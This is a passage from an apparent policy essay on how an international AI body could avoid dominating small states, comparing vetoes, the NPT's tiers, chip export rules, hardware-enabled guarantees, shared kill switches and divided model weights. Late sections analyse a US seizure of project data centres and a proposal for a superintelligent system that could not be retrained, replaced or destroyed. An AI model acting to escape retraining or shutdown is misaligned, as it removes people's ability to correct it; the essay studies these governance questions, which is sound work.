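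Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. He rejected any weakening of the veto. Soviet officials argued that an American-led majority would control both the new authority and any decision to punish.

The Soviet Union had good reason to expect that it would be outvoted without a veto. The UN Security Council had eleven members in 1946, decisions took seven votes, and only Poland reliably sided with the Soviet Union. Without a veto, the United States and its friends could have found the Soviet Union in violation and approved any penalty, including war. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the later stages of the Baruch Plan.

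The Soviet objection identified a real problem, although it was partly self-serving, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb that inspectors would have found. Abolishing vetoes can also produce domination. The plan would have removed the American veto as well as the Soviet one, but a government that expects to win nearly every vote loses little by giving up its veto. The Soviet Union would have been subject to a power it had almost no share in controlling, even though the rule was worded the same for both countries.

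The plan looked better for Mexico and Egypt, which were on the Council that year. Their votes would have counted in deciding whether to punish a great power, as they never could under the ordinary rules.

Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's clause on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would probably prevent Soviet acceptance. The Commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a system of control, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

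China would have similar reasons to reject majority rule in an AI body founded by the United States and its allies. A small state might welcome majority rule if the majority were likely to include states in its position, but it would gain little if allies of one power held nearly all the votes.

### Narrower vetoes

The UN Charter already has a limited rule against parties to a dispute voting on it. A Security Council member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, including votes to investigate it, but a permanent member may still veto sanctions or force. Members often complied at first, and Security Council Report cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951. A scholar it quotes found sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In the General Assembly's last session, several states circulated a draft resolution encouraging members to follow the rule, but did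 not put it to a vote.

In an AI body, barring the accused state from voting would stop the United States from blocking an investigation of an American company. But this rule would fail badly in a council of two, because the accused's rival would decide alone. It therefore needs a council with enough members that neither Washington nor Beijing expects to lose every vote.

Someone would also have to decide who counts as a party to a dispute. In November 2024 Russia alone vetoed a draft resolution on the war in Sudan that the other fourteen Security Council members supported. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, connects this veto to the duty to abstain, although Russia was not officially a party to the war. A frontier power could similarly protect a company in an allied country and claim that it had no part in the dispute. The rule would be harder to evade if a court, or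 a vote that nobody can veto, decided who was a party.

If a proposal failed only when two permanent members opposed it, no permanent member could protect itself alone. The 264 vetoed drafts attracted 320 vetoes, so at least 208 of the drafts met only one. Some of those would have failed anyway, because the vetoing state would have looked for a partner. Russia would often have found one in China, which has cast all fifteen of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. The United States would have needed Britain or France, and neither has vetoed anything for more than thirty-five years. The United States would probably lose the most from this change and would likely refuse it.

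The rule would make an AI body much better at stopping dangerous projects. Suppose five powers hold vetoes, and each independently has a 0.3 probability of supporting a given proposal to cut off the small state and a 0.8 probability of supporting a halt to a reckless training run. The table shows how often each proposal would pass if the body needed only the consent of all five.

| Proposal | One veto blocks it | Two vetoes block it |
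|---|---|---|
| Cut off the small state | 0.2% | 3% |
| Halt a reckless run | 33% | 74% |

Under a two-veto rule, a small state accepts a somewhat higher risk of being cut off in return for a much better chance that someone stops a reckless project. This could be a good trade, but the powers' wishes will rarely be independent. The rule also requires several veto holders. If only the United States and China held vetoes, either could act unless both objected, which would expose the small state to each power's separate grudges.

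A treaty could let any twenty states that do not build frontier models veto a cut-off or penalty aimed at one of them. This would protect a government with no powerful patron. The veto would cover only such actions, not the twenty states' own large training runs. The treaty's founders could object that a rich country might buy twenty votes, or that the group might shelter a state hosting a reckless developer's data centres. The treaty could meet the second objection by excluding orders to halt large training runs from the veto. Such an order would still leave the small state's hospitals with the models they already use.

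The twenty states should also have to give their reasons in public. Harish points out that the Council's sanctions committees work by consensus, so any member, including an elected one, can hold up a decision, usually without explanation. China has used this to block sanctions on Pakistan-based militants. If small states could block penalties in the same way, a victim of an AI-enabled attack might never learn who had protected the attacker.

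## Treaties that bind some states more than others

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which 191 states have joined, allows only the five governments with vetoes in the Security Council to have nuclear weapons. It is the best-known two-tier treaty, meaning one that allows some parties to do what it forbids to the rest. Some critics call it nuclear apartheid. Its defenders think the states without the weapons got a good bargain. The dispute matters for AI because several proposals, including Belfield's chip agreement, borrow from the NPT.

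### How the treaty sorts states

Article IX of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by just over two years. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

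| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Having weapons | No limit on their arsenals | Must not make or acquire any (Article II) |
| Passing them on | Must not transfer weapons to anyone or help other states build them (Article I) | Must not receive them or seek help building them (Article II) |
| Inspection | No duty | Must accept it for all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
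| Exports | May supply the lower tier only under inspection (Article III) | The same |
| Peaceful use | A right to nuclear energy and a duty to share technology (Article IV) | The same |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith (Article VI) | The same, though they have no arsenals to give up |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Under voluntary agreements with the agency, each of the five nuclear-weapon states offers some civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency chooses which to visit. Military sites are excluded. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American and British competitors. The United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants partly to address this concern.

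The smallest states get lighter treatment, because a country with very little nuclear material can sign a small-quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a revised one. Saudi Arabia, which is developing a nuclear programme, gave up its protocol in 2024. So within the lower tier, a state's duties increase with its nuclear activity.

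The lower tier also has some power over the treaty's text. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five and every other party then on the IAEA's board. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* lists the board's 35 members for 2025–26. All but India and Pakistan had joined the NPT, so 33 states had a veto, including Togo and Luxembourg. Togo could have blocked an amendment that favoured the five but could not have imposed a new duty on them.

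### Seats for the technically advanced

The IAEA's board oversees inspections and decides whether to report a state to the Security Council. Each year the outgoing board designates thirteen members. Ten are the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the other three are the most advanced in regions not represented among the ten. The agency's General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the remaining 22 for two-year terms.

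Some governments objected to this arrangement before the agency existed. India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). India then received a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia, and South Africa, under apartheid, received the seat for Africa and the Middle East.

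Candidates from the rest of Africa found it harder to win a seat on the board. The only seat that the General Conference gave to Africa and the Middle East in 1957 went to Egypt, and African candidates lost again in 1961 and 1962. As a stopgap, the board let Ghana and Tunisia take part without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership".

A rule that favours the most advanced states can let new ones in, unlike the NPT's cutoff date. But someone has to judge which states are most advanced, and at the IAEA the outgoing board does this. In 1977 it replaced South Africa with Egypt, more because of apartheid than because of either country's nuclear technology. During the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. An AI body that reserved seats for "leading AI states" would have the same problem, because it could count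 chips, models, researchers or patents, and each measure would favour different countries.

Enlarging the board has also proved difficult. In 1999 the members approved eight more seats, but the change requires a list that places every member in a region. Both the board and the General Conference must approve the list, each with 90% of those voting. Slightly more than a tenth of the voters in either body can therefore block the change, and the new seats still did not exist in 2026. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) reported that 17 members belonged to no regional group. These members cannot serve on the board, although the agency's Statute refers to "the sovereign equality of all its members".

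### Nuclear apartheid

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, made the best-known case against the NPT in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. Western governments kept their nuclear weapons because they believed that deterrence worked, and Singh asked why it would not also work for India, which had a nuclear-armed China on its border. He argued that the world could either disarm or accept that every state had an equal claim to security.

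The comparison with apartheid is unfair in some ways. States join the NPT by choice, whereas South Africa classified people by race without their consent. India stayed out and lost access to most nuclear trade but kept its independence. Singh's argument is also too broad, because if the need for security entitles India to the bomb, it entitles Bangladesh to one as well. Still, each of the five recognized nuclear powers treats nuclear weapons as essential to its own safety but too dangerous for almost anyone else, and they have never had a good answer to Singh's question.

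Defenders of the treaty can reply that states without nuclear weapons helped to design it. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the weapons spreading. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Article VI was added because non-nuclear states demanded a binding duty on disarmament. Mayhew notes that many of these states also insisted on the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

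They gained security too. A state that gives up nuclear weapons gets the same promise from its neighbours. The hypothetical state of three million people could never have afforded such weapons, so it would give up almost nothing in return for that promise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation. American alliances and the cost of the weapons surely also helped.

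### Unfairness and domination

Suppose the NPT consisted only of the 1967 date and the two sets of duties, and everyone kept their promises. A small state could call the treaty unfair, since having tested a bomb early is a poor reason for a permanent privilege. But the date is fixed, so no government could choose which tier another state belongs to. The United States, for example, could not threaten to move the small state to a different tier because of how it votes at the UN. The small state could also withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

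This seems much closer to unfairness than to domination. The small state lacks the share of control over the rule that Pettit would want it to have, but no one can use the rule against it at will. Gädeke and MacRae would probably disagree, since the treaty still ranks some parties above others.

A fixed rule can still support domination if it removes the weaker side's means of defence. The five already had nuclear weapons before the NPT, but the treaty requires its other members to go without them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022, although Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons, because Moscow controlled their launch. Many non-nuclear states therefore want a legally binding promise, absent from the NPT, that the five will not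 attack them with nuclear weapons.

The great powers also have wide discretion over how the wider regime works. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their exports. Its later rules barred most nuclear sales to states outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless all their nuclear facilities were under inspection. In September 2008 the group, under heavy American pressure, exempted India. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons. It thus gained much of the nuclear trade that other states had obtained by renouncing the bomb.

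The suppliers had grounds for treating India differently from Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But they exempted India because they wanted to, without publishing a test that any state could try to meet, and they have never given Pakistan the same treatment. The 1967 date avoids this kind of arbitrary power.

Enforcement is selective too. When the IAEA's board finds a breach, it reports the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Within days Israel, which has never joined the NPT and almost certainly has nuclear weapons, began bombing Iran, including its nuclear sites, and the United States then joined in. That September the agency's director general said the attacks had completely suspended inspections there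 (IAEA (2025)). Other states had good reason to worry about Iran, which had stockpiled uranium enriched far beyond what power reactors need, but Israel and the United States chose the penalty themselves instead of leaving it to the Security Council.

### The duty nobody can enforce

Article VI sets no date for disarmament and names no one to judge whether the five are complying. The Marshall Islands tried and failed to bring the matter before the International Court of Justice. The treaty at first ran for only 25 years, so states without the weapons could bargain over its extension in 1995. Indonesia and several others wanted renewable 25-year terms, which would have let them bargain again in 2020. A majority could have chosen fixed periods, but the conference made the treaty permanent, alongside decisions on disarmament goals and stronger reviews. One of those goals, a treaty banning all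 nuclear tests, was ready for signature in 1996 but has still not come into force.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia scrapped old ones. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its own. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a date for giving up its weapons.

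The NPT's 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreement, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to this one regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously.

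The changes to the draft support Chatham House's view. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version left out the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. It also dropped criticism of states that were modernising and enlarging their arsenals. An earlier draft would have required the five nuclear-weapon states to present national reports and discuss them openly in every review cycle. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) explains that the final text limited this to one cycle, in private, and that many non-nuclear states blamed lobbying by nuclear-armed ones. The dispute between Iran and the United States may have prevented agreement, but the text already offered non-nuclear states very little.

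Some of these states have written the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021 and bans the weapons for every party alike. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that its members met in New York until 4 December and condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, because states without a dangerous technology can agree on equal rules among themselves but cannot make its owners accept them.

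### What tiers would do in AI

A treaty could reserve frontier training for states whose companies had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before 1 January 2027. The United States would qualify, and China probably would. France, where the developer Mistral is based, might well not qualify, though it probably would if the threshold were 10²⁵. The negotiators' choice of threshold could therefore decide for decades whether France may train frontier models.

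Under a rule based on chip stocks, a state's rank would depend on whether the treaty counted chips by location or by owner. Gulf states that host large data centres for American companies would rank high by location but much lower by owner.

A limit that applies equally to all states can still favor those that developed the technology before it took effect. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, American and Chinese companies could keep selling their existing models, while no one else could train a model to match them. India, which wants to build its own models, could make much the same argument that Singh made in 1998, and Pakistan has already warned of gatekeeping.

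The nuclear bargain offered states in the lower tier peaceful use of nuclear technology in return for forgoing weapons. For AI, this might mean guaranteed access to medical and educational models, together with a right to train any model below the limit. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material because most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Peaceful and hostile uses of AI would be hard to separate, because a model that finds security flaws in a small state's own software can also find them in a neighbour's.

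Promised benefits may also turn out to be worthless. Article V of the NPT offered non-nuclear states cheap nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, with no charge for research. Enthusiasm faded as the dangers became clearer, and no state ever used the offer. A promised share of future AI profits might be very valuable, or it might prove worthless too.

Nuclear disarmament has no exact equivalent for frontier AI. The leading states could stop large training runs, delete their most dangerous models or put them under joint control. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a warhead and then account for the material, but deleting a model does not show that no copies exist. Inspectors could more easily check whether anyone still had enough chips in one place to run a copy at scale.

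### Where the nuclear comparison fails

South Korea and Germany became rich without nuclear weapons, but a country without good AI might fall behind in medicine, software, manufacturing and much else, so the lower tier would lose far more under an AI treaty. Belfield also points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, in which each sensitive item on the suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An excluded state would therefore have fewer alternative suppliers.

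Unlike the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, the leading AI developers are private companies. If only two countries could host frontier training, their companies would get a protected world market. Those companies would also have commercial reasons to resist inspection. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets.

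The speed of AI progress matters most to whether international control would dominate smaller states. The NPT's cutoff date for counting as a nuclear-weapon state has needed no revision in almost sixty years, because whether a state had tested a bomb by then cannot change. No training threshold could last nearly that long. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 10²⁵ in two years and about 10²⁴ in four. To keep that ability out of reach, the limit would have to fall until it also covered ordinary medical projects.

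Belfield describes thresholds that are instead meant to rise over time. In 2024, governments used 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as the line for extra scrutiny, and they intended to raise it so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. That would spare small developers, but models just below the line would become steadily more capable.

The best defence of the NPT's inequality is that it is fixed and published, so nobody can adjust it to suit themselves. This defence would not hold for long for an AI treaty, because its threshold would have to be revised repeatedly. Whoever revises it would decide each time which countries may build what, and a small state with no part in the revisions would be subject to their judgement.

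### Avoiding permanent tiers

| Rule | Who may train frontier models | What a newcomer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status fixed by date | The states that qualified | Nothing | Makes an early lead permanent |
| Equal limit for all | Nobody | The same as everyone else | Owners of existing models keep their lead |
| Privileges that expire | The founders, for a set period | Bargain again at the deadline | The founders may be too strong to bargain with by then |
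| Duties that grow with capability | Anyone who accepts the duties | Build and accept inspection | More developers means more risk |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that an equal ban can bind great powers. It bans the weapons for every member. The heaviest duties fall on members that had stockpiles, which must destroy them under inspection and at their own expense. The United States and Russia missed their deadlines by years, but in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Some members have broken the rules, most clearly Syria. But the great powers had little military use for these weapons by the 1990s, so giving them up was much easier than giving up frontier AI would be.

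If the founding states insist on privileges, the treaty could let those privileges expire while its safety rules continue. Had the whole NPT lapsed in 1995, the five nuclear-weapon states would have lost their advantages, but the non-nuclear states would also have lost their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could keep its training limits and inspections in force but end the founders' extra votes and exclusive right to train frontier models after, say, five years, unless most of the other members agreed to renew them. Those members could then punish the founders by refusing renewal, without making anyone less safe.

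If duties grew with capability, a health ministry retraining a small model might only have to register it, while a company planning a much larger run would need inspectors on site and outside approval, wherever it was based. American and Chinese developers would bear most of the burden at first, and India could join them by accepting the same checks. Saudi Arabia made a similar move when it gave up its small-quantities protocol. Who gave the approvals would still matter, because a two-member board could refuse every newcomer even if the rule were open to all.

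A more serious objection is that open entry could make everyone less safe. If each frontier project independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, two projects would create a risk of about 4%, and ten about 18%. This is a good reason to limit the number of projects, but it doesn't settle which countries should have them. A treaty could license a fixed number for a few years at a time and let groups of states compete for the licences, with safety as the main test. The United States is very unlikely to agree to a contest it might lose, but it might agree to have inspectors start with its own data centres, much as it offered its civilian reactors for inspection in the 1960s.

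## Who can cut off access or shut systems down

Votes in an AI body matter less if one member has the chips, data centres and models on its own territory. That member could lose a vote and still order a company to switch a model off. The hypothetical state of three million people has none of these things, so it needs to know who could disable the model its hospitals use and who could prevent that.

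| Means of enforcement | Who holds it | Whom it works against | Whether a small state could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | The few states whose companies design or make them | Any state that needs new chips | No |
| Withdrawing access to models | The government of the developer's home country | Anyone who rents the model | No |
| Rules built into chips | The states whose signatures the chips require | Everyone who uses those chips, including the strongest states | Only through a shared vote or seat |
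| Shut-off switches | The states that the treaty names | The host of the data centres and everyone who relies on them | Only if the treaty gave it a switch |
| Divided model weights | The founders | Any founder that tries to use the model alone | No |

### Withholding chips

Blocking chip exports works slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. It hurts most when a state wants to expand its data centres or replace old equipment. In the United States, this power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.

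Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian company, but not to supply an American-owned data centre in Malaysia. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system.

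The rule also affects chips already abroad. A data centre in any country now needs an American licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports a threshold equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If the small state had paid for a national data centre by renting half of it to a Chinese company, it would have 90 days to get Washington's permission to continue.

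The stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from avoiding export limits by renting the same chips in third countries. That is a reasonable aim for a government with such limits, and the rule is public. But the bureau invited comments only after the rule took effect, and "higher-than-normal risk" leaves a lot to its judgement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also says that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks with Beijing, so his department both negotiates with China and helps decide which other countries can buy chips freely.

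Other countries received better terms the same year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chip sales to China. In July another of the bureau's rules gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Brazil and the Emirates ended the year in very different positions, but neither controls what the bureau does next.

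### Withdrawing access to models

A government can cut off access to a model much faster than it can deprive a country of chips. The US order of June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 took effect as soon as the company received it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but it thought the flaw was too minor to justify a recall. It still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process.

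The restrictions lasted 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Washington first restored access to the more powerful Mythos model for a group of government-approved organisations. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A ministry in a small state would not have known how to join either group.

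Days after the order, Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described allies' alarm at the G7 summit. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that the episode strengthened Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American companies that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning too.

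Washington's June order cut off foreign users without needing a special rule such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That tiered rule, which the bureau formally repealed in November 2026, would also have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models.

### Rules built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to build limits into AI hardware. A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's activity. It might, for example, block training runs above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. The processor would accept new rules only if certain states had approved them with cryptographic signatures. The technology is not ready. If it were adopted, which states could approve rules would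 matter more to a small state than most of the votes in a treaty body.

In the simplest version, every approver must sign, so each has a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a few major states or blocs. Alternatively, any *k* of *n* votes could change the rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this unless it had enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise the others could write a rule that slowed the type of chip or model that state mainly used, perhaps to punish it or force it to share its technology. It would therefore demand either enough votes to block changes or a veto as an approver.

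Suppose a change needs six of nine votes, so four votes can block it. If the United States and China each insist on four, everyone else shares one vote. That vote never affects the result, because the two powers can pass any change together, and either of them plus the remaining vote has only five. The table shows what happens if a change requires more votes.

| Votes needed out of nine | Votes needed to block | Votes left if the United States and China each take a blocking share | What the other states can do |
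|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Nothing |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Block a change if all three votes go against it |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | Block a change with any two votes |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | Block a change with any one vote |

A higher voting threshold helps smaller states, because the great powers can protect themselves with fewer votes. But it would also make it harder for members to tighten the rules when they discovered a new danger.

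Aarne and Petrie also suggest letting smaller states act together as one approver, to give them a reason to join. A small state that persuaded most of that group could block a rule that Washington and Beijing both wanted. No other published design for shared control gives it that much power. But expiry dates would weaken this veto, because each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would then lock. Expiry dates protect a small state when they end penalties, but these would end its permission to use a computer. In the basic version, a majority of approvers could extend the old rules. With only three approvers, the United States and China could refuse to extend them until the smaller states gave in, a risk that Aarne and Petrie recognise.

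A fallback could solve much of this problem. In Aarne and Petrie's version, which they compare to a bill of rights, the chips would still run small computations after the current rules expired, and perhaps any model the approvers had once confirmed as safe. The hospitals could then keep reading scans during any dispute, as long as their model ran on chips inside the country. Aarne and Petrie think the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

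### Shared shut-off switches

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan gives the nine founders kill switches to deter an American takeover, but does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone.

The number of founders needed to shut the system down matters a lot to anyone who relies on the model. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 5% chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown. If any one of them can order it, the chance of a shutdown is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. If four must agree, it is less than 0.1%. The second rule would make the small state's hospitals far safer, but it would give the founders less protection from the United States, which could prevent a shutdown by keeping five of its eight partners on its side.

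Chips that need a regular operating licence raise the same question. Aarne and Petrie describe one version in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing, which would give lagging states some leverage over the leaders. In another version, a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. A small state on bad terms with the United States could still get its licence from China, unless the two had agreed to refuse together.

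### Model weights divided among nine founders

The plan would also encrypt the model's weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them, so any four could block it. The five English-speaking founders would need at least one of Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to unlock the model, and those four could together keep it locked.

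The United States would count as one founder in nine when unlocking a model, despite holding 52% of the equity. It might win a vote to deploy a model and still be unable to unlock it. The lock would give the other founders a practical veto that the draft treaty does not include.

If nine founders each held one of the parts needed to unlock a new model, and any six parts were enough, a small state outside the group would have no say. If four founders kept the model locked because of a quarrel among themselves, the state could only wait. If six agreed to use the model in a way that threatened the state, it could not block them. The founders could create a tenth part for non-members to hold jointly and raise the requirement to seven. Any four holders could still keep the model locked, but the non-members could now be one of those four, and their part would decide the matter whenever exactly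 six founders wanted to unlock the model.

Requiring more founders to agree would make the model harder to misuse but easier to withhold. If eight of the nine had to agree, any two could withhold it. The treaty could avoid this problem for hospitals by requiring six founders to agree to unlock a new model and six to agree to stop a service already in use.

### If the United States seized the data centres

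Half of the project's computing would be on American territory. If the US government took control of those sites a week after the project built AGI, the other founders could, on paper, shut the sites down and refuse to unlock the weights, which would leave the United States without a model to run. They could carry on with the half of the computing that they host, since six of the eight could unlock the model without American consent.

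These safeguards would probably be weaker in practice. The switches would be inside buildings that American forces now controlled. The lock would protect weights in storage, but the project would already have unlocked any model in daily use. American companies might well have built the model, and their engineers could try to train another. The other governments would also have only hours to decide whether to shut down a system that their own hospitals and armies used. They would be confronting a country that many of them rely on for defence.

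The safeguards might delay a takeover and make it more expensive, but probably wouldn't stop a determined one. A delay could still be valuable if the United States needed Dutch machines or Japanese materials in the meantime. It would be worth much less if the AI were advancing so fast that the United States no longer needed its allies.

A newsletter essay from Forethought proposes a harsher deterrent, in which allies could destroy American data centres if Washington broke a promise to give them access to frontier AI. Washington might not believe such a threat, because the United States is a nuclear power. The essay also considers training a superintelligent system to refuse to crush other countries, but concedes that this would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain, replace or destroy the system. Confirming that would be more like predicting "who would win this civil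 war" than checking a technical property. Shared switches have a similar problem, because an inspector can confirm that a switch works today but not that the host could never regain control.

The small state would have no part in any of these decisions, and it would benefit from the switches only as long as nobody had to use them. If the founders shut down the American sites, the state's hospitals might lose their model, and if the seizure succeeded, the state would depend on a dominant power.

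### Whether anything else would bind the strongest member

Defenders of shared technical control can reply that the alternatives are even weaker. The United States can veto a Security Council resolution, and it abandoned its own tiered chip rule before enforcing it. If a rule were built into chips, no government could drop it just by announcing a new policy. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with its own chip factories could still leave by making unrestricted chips, but the other states would have time to react. This is a strong argument for limits on the largest training runs, because a small state has no other way to stop a reckless project in California or Beijing.

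Automatic rules also leave less room for favouritism. A chip that blocks runs above a certain size applies the same test to a health ministry and to OpenAI, and no official can treat the ministry differently because of how its government voted at the UN. But the states that write the rules keep their discretion, and could write one that slows a single country's chips. Aarne and Petrie would like future chips to reject unfair rules, but they find it difficult to define unfairness precisely enough. A chip also often can't detect whether a computation is dangerous, because the harm depends on what someone does with the result. People would have to judge such cases, which could again leave a small state dependent on their discretion.

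The strongest member might also secretly free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign any changes, leaving everyone else bound. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they had done. Other states could then drop their own limits as soon as they detected a breach. Reporting also wouldn't give anyone a new way to shut down a hospital, but it wouldn't physically stop a great power from breaking the agreement.

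States could also apply different rules to different chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that vetoes might cover only the chips used to develop AI, while the fallback rules would cover those that run existing models. Washington and Beijing could then stop each other's frontier training without being able to shut down the AI systems used in the small state's hospitals. Engineers would first have to find a reliable way to prevent chips meant for running models from being used to develop them, which may be difficult because the same hardware can usually do both.

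## How a smaller state could challenge an international AI body

An international AI body could mistakenly cut off a country's hospitals from AI, perhaps because criminals had used a stolen government account to attack a neighbour's power grid. The hypothetical state of three million people would then want to do more than ask the same officials to reconsider. Pettit and other republicans hold that power is less arbitrary when those subject to it can contest it, which means challenging a decision before someone who did not make it, with a real chance of changing it.

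### What a challenge needs

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, likens voters to authors and citizens who challenge decisions to editors. Newspaper editors reject or change some articles, but they also influence articles they never touch, because writers anticipate their objections. This indirect influence would matter most to the small state. Its diplomats have dropped complaints because they worried about how the board's founders would react. If the diplomats had a credible route of appeal, the board would also have to worry about how they would react.

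Pettit sets three preconditions for this kind of power. Both sides must accept some considerations as relevant, the decision-makers must be open about what they do and why, and everyone must trust whoever hears the challenge. Pettit thinks an international body can meet them as long as no country or group of countries dominates it. He expects governments to secure these conditions more easily than citizens do at home, because governments are fewer and have more means of persuasion. This expectation is plausible for Germany but much less so for a state of three million people.

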